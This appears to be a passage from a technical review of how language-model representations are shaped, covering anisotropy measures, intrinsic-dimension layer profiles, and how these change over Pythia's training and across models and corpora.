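Suppose the first two coordinates of four tokens are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The table gives both measures for three choices of a third coordinate.

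| Third coordinate of the four tokens | Mean cosine | Mean cosine after centring | Top share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.87 | −0.33 | 0.50 |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0.99 | −0.33 | 0.90 |

Adding 3 to every token's third coordinate raises the mean cosine from −0.33 to 0.87, although it moves the cloud without changing its shape. A shared offset like this leaves all distances unchanged, so it does not affect nearest-neighbour estimates of intrinsic dimension. It does lower matrix-based entropy as Skean and colleagues define it, because their formula does not centre the vectors. When the third coordinate takes values of 8 and 12, it dominates both the mean cosine and the top share. It raises the mean cosine because it is large in every token, and the top share because it varies more than the other two coordinates.

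Centring brings the mean cosine back to −0.33 in all three cases, including the one where a single direction accounts for 90% of the variance. Centred vectors add up to zero, so if they are equally long, their mean cosine is always $-1/(n-1)$, whatever the shape of the cloud. A mean cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence of an even spread. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) also notes that a cloud can be anisotropic even when randomly chosen words have cosines near zero.

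*IsoScore* (2021) introduced a score for how evenly variance is spread. One of its tests used points with equal spread in 10 dimensions and moved their common mean from 0 to 20, which a sound measure of shape should ignore. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, show that a later variant, IsoScore\*, reduces to

$$\frac{1}{d-1}\left(\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}-1\right),$$

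where $\lambda_i$ is the variance in direction $i$. The score is 1 for equal variances and 0 if only one direction has any. For variances of 100, 10, 1 and 0.001, it is 0.07 and the top share is 0.90.

### Earlier findings and the bell-shaped profile

In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh found high cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, which is not a transformer. In 2021, William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel showed that a few coordinates, often only one to three, can dominate these similarities, as the third coordinate does in the table. They also found that other coordinates matter more to a model's behaviour.

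Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, measured the top share on Wikipedia text, in batches of at least 4,096 token vectors. In decoders, which are transformers that predict the next token, the profile was bell-shaped, peaking in the middle layers. The decoders included GPT-2, Llama-2, Falcon and OPT models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Encoders, which are bidirectional models such as BERT, had a flatter profile. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* found that GPT-2 became steadily less isotropic towards its upper layers, so the bell shape may depend on the measure or the text.

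First tokens could produce the bell shape. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the vectors are first tokens, which all have length $L$ and the same direction, while the others have length 1 and spread evenly over many directions. The top share is then roughly

$$\frac{fL^2}{1+fL^2}.$$

If first tokens make up 0.3% of the cloud, the top share is 0.23 when they are 10 times as long as the other tokens, 0.73 at 30 times and 0.97 at 100 times. Massive activations make first tokens at least 10 times as long through the middle layers of many networks and mostly disappear near the end, so the top share would rise and fall as it does in decoders. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not mention excluding first tokens. Repeating their measurement without those tokens would show how much of the bell-shaped curve remains.

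Researchers also disagree about what causes anisotropy. Razzhigaev and colleagues summarise an older theory that it comes from next-token training, especially in models that use one table of vectors for both input and output tokens. Many tokens are rare, and training tends to push their vectors in a common direction. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) reports anisotropy in language models whose training should avoid this problem, and in transformers trained on other kinds of data. According to Razzhigaev and colleagues, the language models tested in that paper included some that process single characters and so have no long list of rare tokens. Godey and colleagues also found that adding a shared offset to the inputs makes attention scores vary more, so each token can concentrate its attention on fewer others. These findings suggest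 that anisotropy comes from the attention mechanism and may be useful to it.

### Three results for Pythia

In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) define isotropy as an even distribution around the origin and report that the large Pythia models have it. They conclude that training a transformer on language does not always produce anisotropy.

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) found almost the opposite. In Pythia-6.9B, the mean cosine was about 0.8 and changed little from layer to layer, compared with about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In September 2026, *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz) found that Pythia-1.4B had a much higher top share and a much lower IsoScore than Mamba-1.4B, a state-space model of the same size.

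| | Machina and Mercer | Schulte and Rügamer | Ben-Artzy and Schwartz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia models | Large models | 6.9B | 1.4B |
| Layers | Last | All, with the last treated separately | All |
| Tokens | Last token of each text | Last token of 10,000 WikiText prompts | About 500,000 tokens from 1,500 web texts |
| Does a shared offset count? | Yes | Yes | No, for top share and IsoScore |
| Result | Isotropic | Mean cosine about 0.8 before the last layer | More anisotropic than Mamba |

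The choice of layer most likely explains why Machina and Mercer disagree with Schulte and Rügamer. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) lists Machina and Mercer's work among studies of the final token's last-layer vectors. Schulte and Rügamer left the last layer out of their main comparison because the final normalisation changes it so much. When they included it, mean cosine dropped at that layer, most visibly in Pythia, and they think the normalisation is probably responsible. This fits Machina and Mercer's explanation that the final normalisation in the large Pythia models is optimised for isotropy. The vectors can therefore share a strong common direction throughout the network until the final normalisation removes most of it.

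The learned shift in layer normalisation makes this possible. In the example with a third coordinate of 3, shifting that coordinate by −3 would reduce the mean cosine from 0.87 to −0.33 without changing the cloud's shape. Llama and Mistral use a simpler normalisation without a shift, and also have much less lean to remove.

The other differences between these two studies explain less. Model size is unlikely to be the reason, because Pythia-6.9B is one of the larger models in its family. Token position is also unlikely, because both studies used last tokens. Schulte and Rügamer do not mention centring the activations before calculating cosines, and centring would normally have brought the mean cosine close to zero. But centring would explain the disagreement only if Machina and Mercer's calculations removed the offset, even though their definition counts an offset as anisotropy.

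It is unclear why Pythia's activations have a higher mean cosine than Llama's and Mistral's. Many prompts may end on the same common tokens, which would raise the mean cosine, but this would probably affect all three models because they were given text from the same dataset. The difference may instead come from training settings. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* found that larger batches consistently raise effective rank and that reducing weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, substantially lowers it. Neither change had a consistent effect on performance. Effective rank and mean cosine are different measures, but the result shows that models with similar designs and abilities can differ in geometry because of how they were trained.

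### Pythia compared with state-space models

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's result only partly conflicts with Machina and Mercer's. They accept that Pythia may be less anisotropic than other transformers but argue that it is still much more anisotropic than Mamba. They also measured every layer and found higher effective rank in the state-space models in all but the final ones, so the contrast is weakest near the part of the network that Machina and Mercer studied.

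Model size does not seem to matter here either. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that top share and IsoScore hardly changed with size, and that larger transformers, including Llama and Qwen models, also had one dominant direction. Size may matter for other measures, though. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the cosine similarity between tokens rises with depth in small models such as GPT-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, and contrasts them with larger ones.

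The top share could depend heavily on whether first tokens are included. The 500,000 vectors come from 1,500 texts, so about 0.3% of them belong to first tokens, the same fraction as in the example above. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz do not mention removing them. If the first-token vectors in Pythia-1.4B are 100 times as long as the others, they alone could raise the top share to 0.97. Repeating the measurement on five random samples changed Pythia's top share by less than 0.5% at any layer, but each sample would contain a similar fraction of first tokens, so this does not rule out that they caused the high share.

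Other evidence suggests that first tokens matter. Schulte and Rügamer's clouds contain only last tokens, and in Pythia-6.9B the entropy of the centred vectors rises in the early layers, meaning that their variance spreads over more directions instead of collapsing onto one. However, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also plotted vectors from factual sentences, using only the last token of one named item, such as "Europe" in a sentence about Western culture. Mamba's vectors were again more spread out than Pythia's halfway through the network. Few of these tokens are likely to begin a sentence, but even a few very long vectors could stretch the plot.

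The comparison gives some support to the idea that attention causes anisotropy. Jamba2 has both attention layers and Mamba layers. Its top share rises after each attention layer and falls steadily over the Mamba layers that follow. Because this happens within one model, differences in training data cannot explain it. The paper also states that IsoScore rises after attention layers, but a higher IsoScore means a more even spread, so this is probably a slip.

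Anisotropy made little difference to what linear probes could recover from the vectors. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained the probes to identify facts such as a person's occupation or a country's official language, and limited how many directions each probe could use. The probes needed similar numbers of directions for Pythia and Mamba. Removing the top principal directions also reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both models, so Pythia's dominant direction does not hold an unusual share of the information about these facts.

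In another test, they compressed each layer's vectors through a narrow bottleneck, put the reconstructions back into the model one token at a time, and measured how much its predictions changed. The change followed similar curves across the layers of Pythia and Mamba, with correlations of about 0.85 to 0.91. These correlations exclude Mamba's last layer, which was much more sensitive. Tokens that were close neighbours in Pythia also tended to be close neighbours in Mamba at similar depths. The top share can therefore differ greatly between two models even if the local arrangement of their tokens is similar.

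### Token frequency and training gradients

Bernas and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on word frequency. They argue that the vectors of frequent tokens stay close to a central position, where a curved surface looks almost flat. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a point that moves 0.1 along the curve ends up only 0.005 away from the tangent, the straight line that touches the circle at the starting point. The point moves about 20 times as far along the tangent as away from it. If it moves only 0.01 along the curve, the ratio is 200.

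Training then strengthens the directions in which the vectors move more. The gradient for a weight matrix is the error signal multiplied by the layer's input, so a direction in which the input barely varies gets only a small update. After many updates, the model relies more on the tangent directions, which makes later updates larger in those directions too. Attention amplifies the difference because its scores multiply two projections of the vectors. Bernas and colleagues limit this argument to small movements and early training.

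One test of the effect of frequency followed each token's row in the embedding table across training checkpoints and measured its average distance from its own mean position. In Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters and in two SmolLM2 models, more frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5. In two EuroBERT encoders, the correlations were −0.2 and 0.1. For Pythia, this supports the first step of the argument, but it does not show that the hidden states of frequent words vary less across contexts, because the test measured only how the embedding table moved during training.

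The gradient test compared gradients along the main directions of variation in activations from early checkpoints with gradients along an equal number of perpendicular directions. Late in training, at the input to the first layer of Pythia-410M, the main directions had 75 times as much gradient energy per direction as the perpendicular ones. Removing the main directions raised the gradients' IsoScore\* by 7.6%, while removing the perpendicular ones lowered it by 0.1%. The pattern did not hold at the last layer, where removing the main directions lowered the score by 2.8%.

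Much of this result follows from how gradients are calculated. The gradient matrix contains the activations as a factor, so directions in which activations vary a lot will usually have large gradients too. The test shows that directions found early in training remain important later, but it cannot show that the gradients created the anisotropy. A stronger test would be to change the word frequencies in the training text and measure whether anisotropy changes with them.

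Updates to the embedding table are more informative about frequency. In Pythia-1B, early updates for the word "to" were concentrated in a few directions 129 times as strongly as expected by chance, compared with 3.3 times for "generator". Some concentration is guaranteed because Bernas and colleagues found the directions from the same path the updates trace, but this does not explain why the figure is so much higher for a common word. The difference was not stable, and later in the training of Pythia-160M the figure was 2.0 for "the" and 4.5 for "poem".

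Mamba is a problem for any explanation based on frequency alone, because it also learns from text in which a few words are very common, yet its variance is spread much more evenly. The frequency account could still be right if attention is needed to amplify the effect. It also cannot settle the disagreement over mean cosine in Pythia, because Bernas and colleagues centre the activations, which removes any shared offset.

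They also broke down the feed-forward activations of Pythia-410M into a set of component directions. Late in training, one principal direction covered at least 70% of the variance among these components at the last layer, while more than 100 were needed at the middle layer. This is roughly the reverse of the bell-shaped profiles, possibly because those describe the hidden states and this result describes activity inside the feed-forward blocks.

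### What is known about OPT

The main evidence for OPT is the bell-shaped profile that Razzhigaev and colleagues found. Schulte and Rügamer, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, and Bernas and colleagues did not test OPT, so their studies provide no mean cosine for OPT to compare with Pythia's 0.8.

First tokens could affect the top share more simply in OPT than in Pythia. Every OPT text begins with the same start marker, so at each layer the first token has the same vector in every text. If that vector is very long, all the copies add variance in a single direction.

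OPT-350M would help test whether first tokens cause the bell-shaped anisotropy profile, because it normalises after every block, which limits how long the first token's vector can become relative to the others. If first tokens are the cause, the bell should be much weaker in OPT-350M than in OPT-125M or OPT-1.3B, and removing first tokens should flatten the profiles of those two models.

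## How the profiles form during Pythia's training

The shape of a finished model's layer profile could come from training, the architecture or how researchers measure it. Pythia's 154 checkpoints help separate these possibilities, because researchers can run the same texts through each one, from the random weights at step 0 to the finished model at step 143,000, and apply the same estimator.

OPT was released without a series of intermediate training checkpoints, so no one can tell whether its intrinsic dimension (ID) peaked in the later layers from the start of training or whether the peak moved there.

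The checkpoints have gaps, and the largest early one is between steps 512 and 1,000. The studies below also follow only one training run per model size, so the exact steps at which the profiles change could differ with different starting weights.

### From random weights to the final profile

In *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured entropy and path curvature at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, using 1,000 sentences. The table combines their results with those of three earlier studies.

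| Training steps | Change | Pythia model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–64 | Entropy dips briefly | 1B | Liu and colleagues |
| Between 1 and 1,000 | The first token's vector becomes very long, entropy drops and attention sinks appear | 410M, 6.9B, 12B | *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* |
| From about 1,000 | Entropy begins a larger, lasting fall | 1B | Liu and colleagues |
| From about 4,000 | Layers 4–15 differ clearly from the rest | 1B | Liu and colleagues |
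| 512–143,000 | ID rises in every layer and its peak becomes sharper | 6.9B | Cheng and colleagues |
| 1–143,000 | Entropy and curvature fall in the middle layers, while the earliest layers soon settle | 410M | Skean and colleagues |

The timing of the first token's change is only approximate. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran a single maths problem through the models at steps 1, 1,000, 2,000 and six later points. They place the change around step 1,000, but it could have happened at any time after step 1. The Pythia-1B checkpoints are more closely spaced and suggest that the lasting fall in entropy does start near step 1,000, at least in that model. Low entropy and a long first vector then occur together for the rest of training, as the spectral bound requires.

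Skean and colleagues suggest that the earliest layers settle early in training because they mainly turn raw tokens into a basic representation, which a model can learn quickly, while the middle layers keep changing as the model learns to use longer-range patterns. For entropy, a simpler explanation is that the first token's vector is very long in the middle layers but not in the earliest ones.

It could also account for much of the split in Pythia-1B. Liu and colleagues sorted the layers into two groups by their entropy and curvature over the whole of training. Layers 4 to 15 had lower values of both than the other group, which contained layers 0 to 3 and layer 16, the last. The groups barely changed when they repeated the sorting with some checkpoints left out, so the assignment is stable. This doesn't show that two is the right number of groups, because the method returns as many as the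 researcher requests.

The widening gap between layers is better evidence of a real change. For entropy, the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the layers) grew from 0.31 to 0.81. For curvature it quadrupled, from 0.015 to 0.060. If the curvature figures are in radians, as the formula implies, that is an increase from about 0.9° to 3.4°. But a very long first vector lowers the average angle of a 12-token sentence by about 3°, so it could produce a difference of this size without any change in the other tokens. Liu and colleagues do not mention excluding the first token.

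The ID results avoid this problem because they use only last tokens. Cheng and colleagues compared steps 512, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000. At step 512 they estimated ID for the Pile and WikiText from the 4th and 8th nearest neighbours, and at most later steps from the 32nd and 64th. Smaller neighbourhoods usually give higher estimates, so this change is unlikely to explain why ID rises during training.

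A similar hump forms even when the text is limited to simple arithmetic questions. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* tracked Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on questions such as "What is 12 plus 7?" As training progressed, the models developed a profile in which ID rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle and falls towards the output. Every prompt ended with the same answer cue, so differences in the final token cannot have caused the hump.

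### RankMe and the eigenvalue decay exponent

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of training in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They studied Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion. For each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through the model and took the last layer's vector for each text's last token.

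They centred this dataset-level cloud and computed its variance $\lambda_i$ along each principal direction. RankMe is the exponential of the centred cloud's matrix-based entropy, which gives an effective number of directions:

$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

Li and colleagues also call this effective rank, although it uses the variances themselves instead of their square roots.

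The second measure describes how quickly the variances shrink when they are sorted from largest to smallest. In trained language models they roughly follow a power law,

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha},$$

and the exponent $\alpha$ is the eigenvalue decay exponent, which Li and colleagues call α-ReQ. A larger exponent means that fewer directions hold most of the variance. The table shows what an exact power law would give for vectors with 2,048 coordinates, the length used in Pythia-1B.

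| Exponent | 2nd variance relative to the 1st | 10th variance relative to the 1st | RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.32 | about 1,590 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | about 280 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.01 | about 5 |

RankMe cannot exceed the number of coordinates, so it can reach higher values in larger models. The exponent has no such limit, which makes it easier to compare across model sizes.

### Collapse, expansion and compression

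Training loss fell almost steadily, but RankMe fell, rose and then fell again. Li and colleagues divide training into three phases accordingly:

- **Collapse.** The vectors quickly concentrate on a few directions. This happens while the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, is still increasing. OLMo-2-7B could do little but repeat itself at step 1,000, and continued one prompt with the word "dark" over and over.
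- **Expansion.** The cloud spreads into many more directions, and RankMe grows two- or threefold.
- **Compression.** Variance builds up along the leading directions faster than along the others, so RankMe falls and the exponent rises.

The phases came in the same order in Pythia and OLMo, and changing the texts, their length or their number did not alter it. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) used the participation ratio and found a similar sequence within single documents in Pythia-1.4B. OLMo-2-7B showed signs of further expansion and compression later in its training on about 4 trillion tokens, so compression is not necessarily the last phase.

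The main results cover only the last layer, so they do not form a layer profile. Li and colleagues also measured intermediate layers, found the same three phases, and concluded that the last layer is enough to track training. The shared phases show that layers change at similar times, but not which layers have the highest values. For example, RankMe could go from 100 to 200 to 150 in one layer and from 300 to 600 to 450 in another. Both layers would expand and compress together, but the second would always have three times the RankMe of the first.

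RankMe falls late in training while ID keeps rising. These trends can coexist because RankMe describes the cloud as a whole and ID describes small neighbourhoods. Such measures can move in opposite directions, as they did when Lee and colleagues shuffled words. Both studies used last tokens and covered Pythia-6.9B, but their texts differed in length, so confirming that the measures diverge during training would require computing both on the same vectors.

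### Short phrases, facts and the leading directions

Li and colleagues associate expansion with memorising short word sequences. They compared the predictions of five Pythia models with those of a simple predictor, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training text and counts what followed it there. On trivia questions, 72% of these runs were at most four tokens long. The correlation between the models' predictions and the simple predictor's rose during expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

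Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both expansion and compression. On TriviaQA, where a model has to produce the answer, most of the improvement came suddenly, during compression. Li and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA requires the model to combine information over longer stretches of text, which it learns to do during compression. But TriviaQA also includes questions about obscure facts, which may take longer to learn because they occur rarely in the training text. Answers are also scored only as right or wrong, so gradual learning can look sudden in the scores.

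Another of their experiments makes it harder to credit the leading directions with these abilities. They removed the directions with the most variance from the final vectors, or kept only those directions, and tested SciQ again:

| Pythia-1B vectors | SciQ accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directions | 83.8% |
| Top 10 removed | 84.9% |
| Top 50 removed | 83.5% |
| Only the top 10 kept | 22.5% |
| Only the top 50 kept | 31.8% |

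Random guessing among the four options would give 25% accuracy. The directions with the most variance are therefore not sufficient for this task, and apparently not necessary either. Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters gave similar results. Compression may still accompany some useful change in the remaining directions, but increased variance in the top few does not by itself explain better answers.

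### A small model with the same phases

To find a possible cause, Li and colleagues trained a much simpler model, in which one linear map produces the features and a second turns them into scores for classes, which represent vocabulary entries. All three phases appeared when some classes were much more common than others and there were fewer feature dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions. When the researchers removed either condition, the features only expanded and then levelled off.

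In the small model, the common classes separate first, and the main directions of the features line up with those of the classifier. The features then spread out as predictions for common classes become more confident. Rare classes separate last, when no unused dimensions remain. The model therefore encodes the rare classes along existing directions, mostly the strongest one, and effective rank falls.

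Li and colleagues support this with a proof that each direction grows at a rate proportional to its current strength. Proportional growth alone does not reduce RankMe, because directions that grow by the same percentage keep the same shares of the variance. The strongest direction must grow by a larger percentage than the others, as it did in the simulation. The small model shows that word frequencies and limited dimensions can produce the three phases, but not that they do so in Pythia, where attention and many layers also shape the vectors.

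### After pretraining

RankMe keeps changing when developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Li and colleagues tracked an 8-billion-parameter model that started from Llama-3.1 and went through three further stages:

| Stage | What the model learns from | RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Rises |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of better and worse answers | Rises |
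| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Its own answers, scored by an automatic check | Falls |

On problems from a US mathematics competition, reinforcement learning raised the share solved within 16 attempts but reduced the share solved within 256. Li and colleagues link the lower RankMe to a narrower range of solutions. The stages came in a fixed order and used different data, so this comparison can't show that the training method alone determines whether RankMe rises or falls.

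They also fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on one set of conversations. Checkpoints with more pretraining did better on new conversations from that set but did not improve on a different set. The later checkpoints had a higher effective rank (RankMe), so here a higher rank went with poorer transfer to the other set.

### Learned, but not necessarily useful

If a profile is absent at step 0 and present at step 143,000, training must have produced it, since the architecture, texts and estimator are the same. Hosseini and Fedorenko made this kind of comparison for path curvature, using an untrained copy of GPT-2 XL. The evidence that training produces the ID peak is slightly weaker. Cheng and colleagues report that untrained models have no peak, but the earliest checkpoint for which they list settings is step 512, when Pythia has already processed about a billion tokens. Li and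 colleagues found a collapse early in training, so a flat profile at step 512 could in principle be a result of that collapse rather than the profile Pythia had before training. Measuring the public step-0 checkpoint would show whether the profile is flat before training.

Either way, the sharpening of the peak after step 512 depends on learning, but that does not mean the peak improves prediction. Many properties of a model change steadily during training, and any two of them will correlate across checkpoints. For example, RankMe correlated negatively with SciQ accuracy in the five larger Pythia models (−0.64 to −0.89), but accuracy also improved during expansion, when RankMe was rising. The correlation is probably negative because most of the checkpoints come from the compression phase.

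Such correlations can be misleading. Liu and colleagues used the hidden states of Pythia-1B to predict brain activity in people reading the same sentences. Across checkpoints, predictions were better when entropy was lower, with a correlation of about −0.6. After they accounted for training step and layer, this relation reversed in three of the six brain areas they analysed. Lower curvature still went with better predictions in four areas, but this relation was inconsistent in the two smallest Pythia models.

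The link between ID and accuracy also varies with the task. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, answers to multiple-choice questions became more accurate just after the layer where ID peaked. In the larger Pythia models, however, accuracy on arithmetic began to rise after ID reached a low point. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational, and Li and colleagues describe their own results the same way.

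Testing whether the geometry affects prediction requires changing it during training and then measuring how well the model predicts text. King and colleagues did this for curvature, and validation loss stayed about the same when the paths were straighter. Sun and colleagues trained models that had much smaller massive activations and predicted text just as well. There appears to be no comparable experiment for the peak in intrinsic dimension (ID).

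## Repeating the measurements on other models, corpora and languages

A profile found in one trained model on one corpus may be specific to that model or corpus, so researchers repeat the measurement on others. A repeat can reproduce the profile's shape (such as a single hump), the relative depth of its peak, or the peak's height, and it may reproduce some of these but not others. Researchers often compare profiles by their correlation across layers, which does not capture all three.

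Suppose that three models have these dimensions at seven layers:

| Profile | Dimension at layers 1 to 7 | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 16, 24, 30, 24, 16, 10 | 1 |
| B | 40, 43, 48, 50, 47, 43, 41 | 0.99 |
| C | 24, 30, 24, 16, 10, 10, 10 | −0.07 |

B correlates almost perfectly with A, although its peak is 20 higher and rises only half as far above its first-layer value. C has a hump similar to A's and the same peak height, but it peaks two layers earlier and does not correlate with A. The correlation therefore depends on both shape and position and is unaffected by height.

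### A dimension for feed-forward layers

Kim (2026), in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, compared 58 open models from 14 families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Kim took the measurements inside the feed-forward blocks rather than from the hidden states. A feed-forward block expands each token's vector into a much longer one, applies a non-linear function, and shrinks the result with a final matrix before adding it to the residual stream. Kim measured the long vector just before that final matrix.

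For each layer, Kim collected the vectors $h$ of about 100,000 tokens, subtracted their average $\bar h$ and applied PCA. Keeping only the top $d$ principal directions gives an approximate copy of each vector:

$$\hat h^{(d)} = P_d\,(h-\bar h)+\bar h,$$

where $P_d$ removes everything outside those directions. The layer's dimension is the smallest $d$ for which the cosine between a vector and its copy averages at least 0.99. A cosine of 0.99 is an angle of about 8°, and if $\bar h$ is zero, it means that the copy keeps about 98% of the vector's squared length. Kim computed the average cosine at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the vector's length and interpolated between these points, so small differences between layers are approximate.

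This dimension is far larger than the nearest-neighbour estimates for hidden states, which are in the tens. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average layer needs about 6,700 of its 11,008 directions. PCA generally gives higher estimates than nearest-neighbour methods, and a threshold of 0.99 also includes directions with very little variance.

The threshold rule can change the profile even when the data and the PCA stay the same. Kim also tried the more common rule of counting the directions needed to reach a fixed share of the variance, with the share chosen so that both rules gave the same total number of dimensions across all layers. The two profiles had a correlation of 0.975 in Qwen2.5-3B but 0.31 in Gemma-3-4B. In two middle layers of Gemma-3-4B, one direction holds over 90% of the variance. The variance rule assigned these layers 2,176 and 128 dimensions, while the cosine rule assigned them 8,064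 and 8,448. Averaging cosines gives every token equal weight, so a few tokens with extreme activations cannot dominate the result as they can with variance.

### Five English corpora and one Chinese

Kim tested how the choice of corpus affected the measurements on one model, Qwen3-8B, using six corpora. The five English corpora were Wikipedia articles, exam questions, school science questions, descriptions of everyday situations with possible endings, and a broad collection of mostly web text. The sixth was Chinese web text.

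| Comparison of layer profiles in Qwen3-8B | Lowest correlation | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two English corpora | 0.953 | 0.990 | 0.975 |
| Between Chinese and an English corpus | 0.941 | 0.993 | 0.973 |

Changing the language therefore affected the profile's shape and position no more than changing the kind of English text did. Chinese text did raise the profile nearly uniformly across layers, with the average layer needing an additional 6.4% of its available directions. The lowest correlation was between the Chinese text and the English corpus of everyday situations, which Kim attributes to that corpus's unusual content rather than to the language.

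Kim concludes that the profile reflects the model's weights rather than the text. The result supports this for the shape of Qwen3-8B's profile, but this model is a favourable case because its profile is among the most uneven in the study, with a standard deviation across layers of 0.192 (as a share of the available directions). The same random differences between corpora would lower the correlation more in a flatter profile. If those differences were equally large in other models, the mean correlation would be about 0.92 in Llama-3-8B (standard deviation 0.105) and 0.74 in OLMo-2-7B (standard deviation 0.059).

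Chinese is also a major part of Qwen3's training data. OPT and Pythia were trained mostly on English, and their tokenizers split Chinese into many small pieces, so these models' profiles might change more. Testing a language that a model has rarely seen would better show how far the result extends.

### OLMo-2-7B and the link to the residual stream

Kim's vectors describe activity inside one block, so the corpus test does not directly confirm the peak that Cheng and colleagues found in hidden states.

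Kim also measured the output of the feed-forward block, the vector that the model adds to the residual stream, in six models from four families. All six output profiles were higher in the middle layers than in the early and late layers. In five models, the output profiles had correlations of 0.70 to 0.95 with the profiles measured inside the block. The exception was OLMo-2-7B, whose profile inside the block does not rise in the middle layers.

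OLMo-2-7B's profile became more even later in training, as its standard deviation across layers fell by 53% from its peak. In all eight Pythia models, the standard deviation ended within 10% of its peak. Whether a profile replicates can therefore depend on how and for how long a model was trained. A randomly initialised Qwen2.5-3B needed about 91% of its directions on average and had no rise in the middle layers, so the profile of the trained Qwen model is also a result of training.

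### Larger differences between models than between corpora

In 76% of the 58 models, the middle third of the layers had a higher average dimension than the first and last thirds. Most exceptions have no more than 1.7 billion parameters or come from families with fairly flat profiles, such as OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Mistral. Cheng and colleagues found a clear intrinsic dimension peak in the hidden states of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, so a model's hidden states can have a pronounced peak even when its feed-forward activations do not.

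The profiles of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B had a correlation of only 0.53, compared with at least 0.94 for any two corpora in Qwen3-8B. Kim's pruning experiment suggests that the difference between these models is more than measurement noise. It reduced the feed-forward layers of Llama-3-8B to a fixed total width, divided that width among the layers in different ways, and trained each smaller model to imitate the original. The average scores on five benchmarks were:

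| How the width was divided in Llama-3-8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| According to its own profile | 61.72 |
| Equally | 60.85 |
| According to Qwen3-8B's profile | 60.53 |
| According to its own profile turned upside down | 60.48 |

Giving the middle layers more width was not enough to raise the score, because Qwen3-8B's profile gives them even more width than Llama's own profile does and still scored below an equal division. These scores come from single runs. Over three runs, Llama's own profile beat an equal division by an average of only 0.52 points. The corresponding advantage in Qwen3-8B was 2.28 points.

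### Multiple-choice questions

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) used nearest-neighbour estimates instead of PCA and tested 28 open models. On ten sets of English multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the last token of each prompt, where a model must choose an answer letter. The models included GPT-2, Phi, Gemma, Llama and Mistral. The researchers tested Pythia separately, on arithmetic and on sentences that must be completed with a later year than the one given.

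The researchers compared four estimators: the original Levina–Bickel method, its corrected version, TwoNN, and GRIDE with the 20th and 40th neighbours. All four gave a similar hump in the feed-forward outputs. The hump is therefore less likely to come from one formula or neighbourhood size, but all four estimators use distances to near neighbours, so they could share an error.

To compare models with different numbers of layers, the researchers put their profiles on a common scale of relative depth and correlated every pair. They report high correlations between models with similar accuracy, but show them only as heat maps. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the set includes ordinary and chat versions of the same Llama models. The correlations are for feed-forward outputs, while in the residual stream ID changed more smoothly and was closer to a steady rise or fall.

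The hump also depended on the task. It appeared only where a model's accuracy rose well above chance, and it was sharper for questions about cause and effect than for science and mathematics questions. At the last layer of Mistral-7B, the ID of the feed-forward output was 15.9 for humanities questions and 27.7 for one set of cause-and-effect questions. Reporting a single ID for Mistral-7B would therefore be misleading, even for a fixed layer and method.

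### Six smaller models, including OPT and Pythia

In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) measured hidden states in two sizes each of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia. The cloud at each layer contained about 1,800 vectors from all token positions in randomly chosen Wikipedia passages, so it was neither a dataset-level nor a prompt-level cloud.

| Model | Vector length | Peak ID, TwoNN | Peak ID, Levina–Bickel |
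|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
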